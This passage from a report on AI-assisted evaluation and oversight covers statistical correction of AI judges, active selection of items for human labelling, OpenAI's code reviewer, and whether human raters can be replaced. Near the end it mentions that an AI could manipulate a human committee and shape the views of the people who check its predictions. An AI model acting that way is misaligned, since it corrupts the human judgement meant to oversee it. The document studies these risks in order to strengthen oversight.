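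Experts can also check a small share of the AI rater's verdicts, and the developer can use the result to correct the rest. Suppose an AI rater accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. It also accepts 80% of another 500 answers chosen at random, but experts accept only 72% of those. The obvious correction is to subtract 8 points from the AI's figure. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse this method, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference:

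$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is the AI's verdict (1 for accept, 0 for reject), $s$ is the expert's, $N$ is the number of answers that only the AI judged (10,000), and $n$ is the number that both judged (500). The first term is 0.80 and the second is −0.08, so the estimate is 0.72.

The experts' 500 verdicts alone would also give 0.72, but with a larger margin of error than when the AI's verdicts are added. If the AI wrongly accepts 11% of answers and wrongly rejects 3%, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 700 expert verdicts. Weighting the two sources optimally raises that to about 800. This saves paying for about 200 to 300 more expert verdicts, which is useful but much less than the saving from paying for 500 instead of 10,500.

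Dorner and colleagues prove that when the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and appeared only when strong models judged much weaker ones. This limits how much AI judges can help in testing a new model, which is probably better than the available judges in some respects.

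They also show that a judge can agree closely with experts and still rank models wrongly. Suppose every model being judged gets right everything the judge does, and more. The models then disagree with the judge only where they are right and it is wrong, so the best model disagrees most and gets the lowest score. In a partly artificial test on exam questions, GPT-4 labels were 84% accurate but still ranked a series of improved models in exactly the wrong order.

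*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a similar sample to estimate how often the AI judge accepts good answers and how often it accepts bad ones. It then allows for the uncertainty in those estimates when testing a claim about a model. Such methods correct an average but don't identify which of the 10,000 verdicts are wrong, so a developer who trains on the individual verdicts still trains on the errors.

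If the sample shows that the judge has a preference, such as for long answers, every verdict can be corrected for it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helps only when people don't share the preference. On a set of summaries where people also scored longer ones higher, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 0.52 to 0.43. Human labels are therefore needed to tell whether a preference is a bias.

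Random samples also often miss rare mistakes. If the AI rater approves a dangerous dose in one answer in a thousand, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no such answer. The other 10,000 answers would contain about ten of them.

### Choosing the most informative items

A developer can ask people to judge the items that would teach the model most, rather than a random sample. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) splits this into choosing which prompts to send to people and which answers to compare for each prompt.

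Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, work on the choice of answers. Their method at Google DeepMind repeats these steps:

1. The language model writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. A reward model with 100 slightly different versions of its final layers predicts, for every pair of answers, how likely a person is to prefer one to the other.
3. The rater sees the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.
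4. After each batch of 64 choices, the team updates both the reward model and the language model.

For example, one prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Asking a person to choose between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would teach the model almost nothing, so the method prioritized comparing "positive" with "Neutral."

The method looks for disagreement between the predictions, not for close calls. If all 100 versions predict that people will split 50–50, they agree, and another label would add little. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but one person's choice would be strong evidence against one of the two groups.

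This method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000, but a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human raters and also judged the results. The reward model was trained on real human feedback, but unlike people, it doesn't get tired or change its standards during the day. Part of the gain also came from updating the model throughout, which the ordinary method didn't do. The paper's more famous figure, a thousandfold saving at a million choices, is an extrapolation.

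*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises a Google project that used real experts. A model labelled a large pool of items, software found similar items with conflicting labels, and experts judged only those. Between 250 and 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 from ordinary raters, a reduction of 200 to 400 times. (The 10,000 in the title is the largest reduction Google reported.) The items were better chosen and the labels were of higher quality, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Having experts label 400 random items would show how much the choice of items mattered.

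*RLTHF* (2025) applies a similar plan to preference comparisons. A general-purpose model labels everything, a reward model trained on those labels picks out the items likely to be hard, and people correct the labels on those items. The paper reports the same quality as full human labelling with less than half the human work.

People's labels can also guide the AI's labels on other items. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with a set of comparisons that people had checked carefully, using search engines and AI assistants where necessary. They tested a reward model on these and fetched more similar comparisons for those it did worse on. If the model was wrong, they fetched eight. If it gave the right answer a probability $p$ above one half, they fetched $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so 0.9 led to one new comparison and 0.55 to four. AI models labelled the new comparisons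 after seeing similar examples that people had labelled.

The human-labelled examples seem to have helped. AI curation without them raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while putting them in the AI's prompt added 0.9. The team eventually used 26 million comparisons, most of which no one on the project had looked at. Because the AI relies on the human examples, one mistaken label can mislead it on every similar item, so the few human labels are worth checking a second time.

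All these methods, like routing by confidence, can miss errors that the model makes confidently. Part of the budget should therefore go to checking randomly chosen items, which also gives an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI critic that reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read the whole codebase and run the code, which helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

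The reviewer deliberately lets some bugs through. Developers stop reading a tool that is often wrong, and then it catches nothing. The team wants each comment to have a positive expected value:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a minor bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 30. The comment is worth making only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the bug would take ten hours to fix, a probability of just over 7% is enough. A reviewer that follows this formula should therefore mention a bug it is unsure about only if the bug would be serious.

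Checks used in training can be oversensitive because nobody has to read the alarms. Avoiding false alarms matters more when people do have to read them, so the team uses different reviewers for training and for helping people.

Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate is 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding model, and 53% for changes written by people. The team considers these rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer is still effective on AI-written code. The gap could mean that its comments on such code are less accurate, or that authors care less about polishing code they didn't write.

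Whether someone acts on a comment doesn't prove whether it was right. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing a comment and discovering an hour later that "Codex was right and I was the fool". OpenAI hired experienced engineers to judge the comments, but they also struggled because they didn't know the code. The team reports that merged changes are now followed by fewer bug fixes, but gives no figures.

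Trębacz also said that people were starting to rely on the reviewer to verify their code. A clean review is particularly easy to over-trust, because a reviewer that avoids false alarms will leave many real bugs unreported. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and people often have Codex make the reviewer's suggested changes. Codex can therefore write, review and fix the code while the person does little more than approve it.

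Trębacz calls this scalable oversight in practice, meaning anything that helps people's ability to verify code keep up with AI's ability to write it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) use the term to mean protocols for supervising systems that may outperform people. They write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, and the progress they cite is Kenton and colleagues' research on debate. By Trębacz's broader definition, the code reviewer counts, and so would AI raters following a constitution.

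Bodkin and colleagues' more serious objection is that a person's approval means nothing if they don't understand what they are approving. They quote an OpenAI researcher who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They propose another kind of sampling, in which independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop. OpenAI's figures show that people respond to the reviewer, and an audit like this could show whether they still understand the code.

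### Whether people can be left out

Bridgers and colleagues, who worked on the DeepMind fact-checking study, argue that developers can't stop asking people about values, however good AI raters become. Something is a human value only if people hold it, so people are by definition the source of the answer. The researchers accept that people can be hasty or confused about their own values, and would let AI help people deliberate, for example by drafting a constitution for them to criticise. But people would still have to confirm the result.

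A critic who replied to them agrees that human values come from people but argues that people don't have to be consulted repeatedly. A committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a good enough model could predict its verdict. If the prediction is accurate, holding the meeting adds nothing and may do harm, because an AI can manipulate a real committee, while a prediction of what the committee would have said is harder to tamper with. The critic also doubts that better deliberation would settle matters, since people's conclusions depend on what they happened to read and how someone framed the question.

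*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) helps sort out this dispute by distinguishing three roles raters may have: extending the developer's own judgement to new cases, providing evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. Predictions could replace raters in the first role, because the developer can check them against its own verdicts. They could also replace raters in the second, if they are accurate enough. But if raters have authority because of who they are, as voters do, correctly predicting their decision isn't the same as letting them decide.

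When the prediction is only evidence, someone still has to check it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether a model can replace human raters in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test leaves out one human rater at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining raters. If the model matches them at least as well as the person does in enough of these comparisons, the developer has a case for using it on similar items.

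Predicting a committee is harder to check. The developer would have to fix who sits on it, what they read and how long they talk, because a different procedure could produce a different answer. The developer would also have to record the model's predictions before the committee met. A second committee should judge the same questions, because disagreement between the committees limits how accurately a model can be expected to predict either one. The questions should include new situations and ones where the verdict is not obvious, or the model could score well by repeating the usual view.

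This test takes a lot of human time. To be 95% confident that the model is wrong less than 1% of the time, the developer would need about 300 questions with no wrong predictions. If 12 people spend two hours on each question, that is 7,200 hours, almost as many as for the 10,000 critiques, and a second committee would double it. The developer could then use the model for many more decisions, so the time might well be worth spending. But the developer would need to repeat the test as people's values changed and new kinds of decision came up.

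The critic's point about manipulation also applies to the test. If the committee members have spent years taking advice from the same AI, they may agree with its predictions because it has shaped their views. The developer would need some people whom the AI had influenced less, and they may become hard to find.
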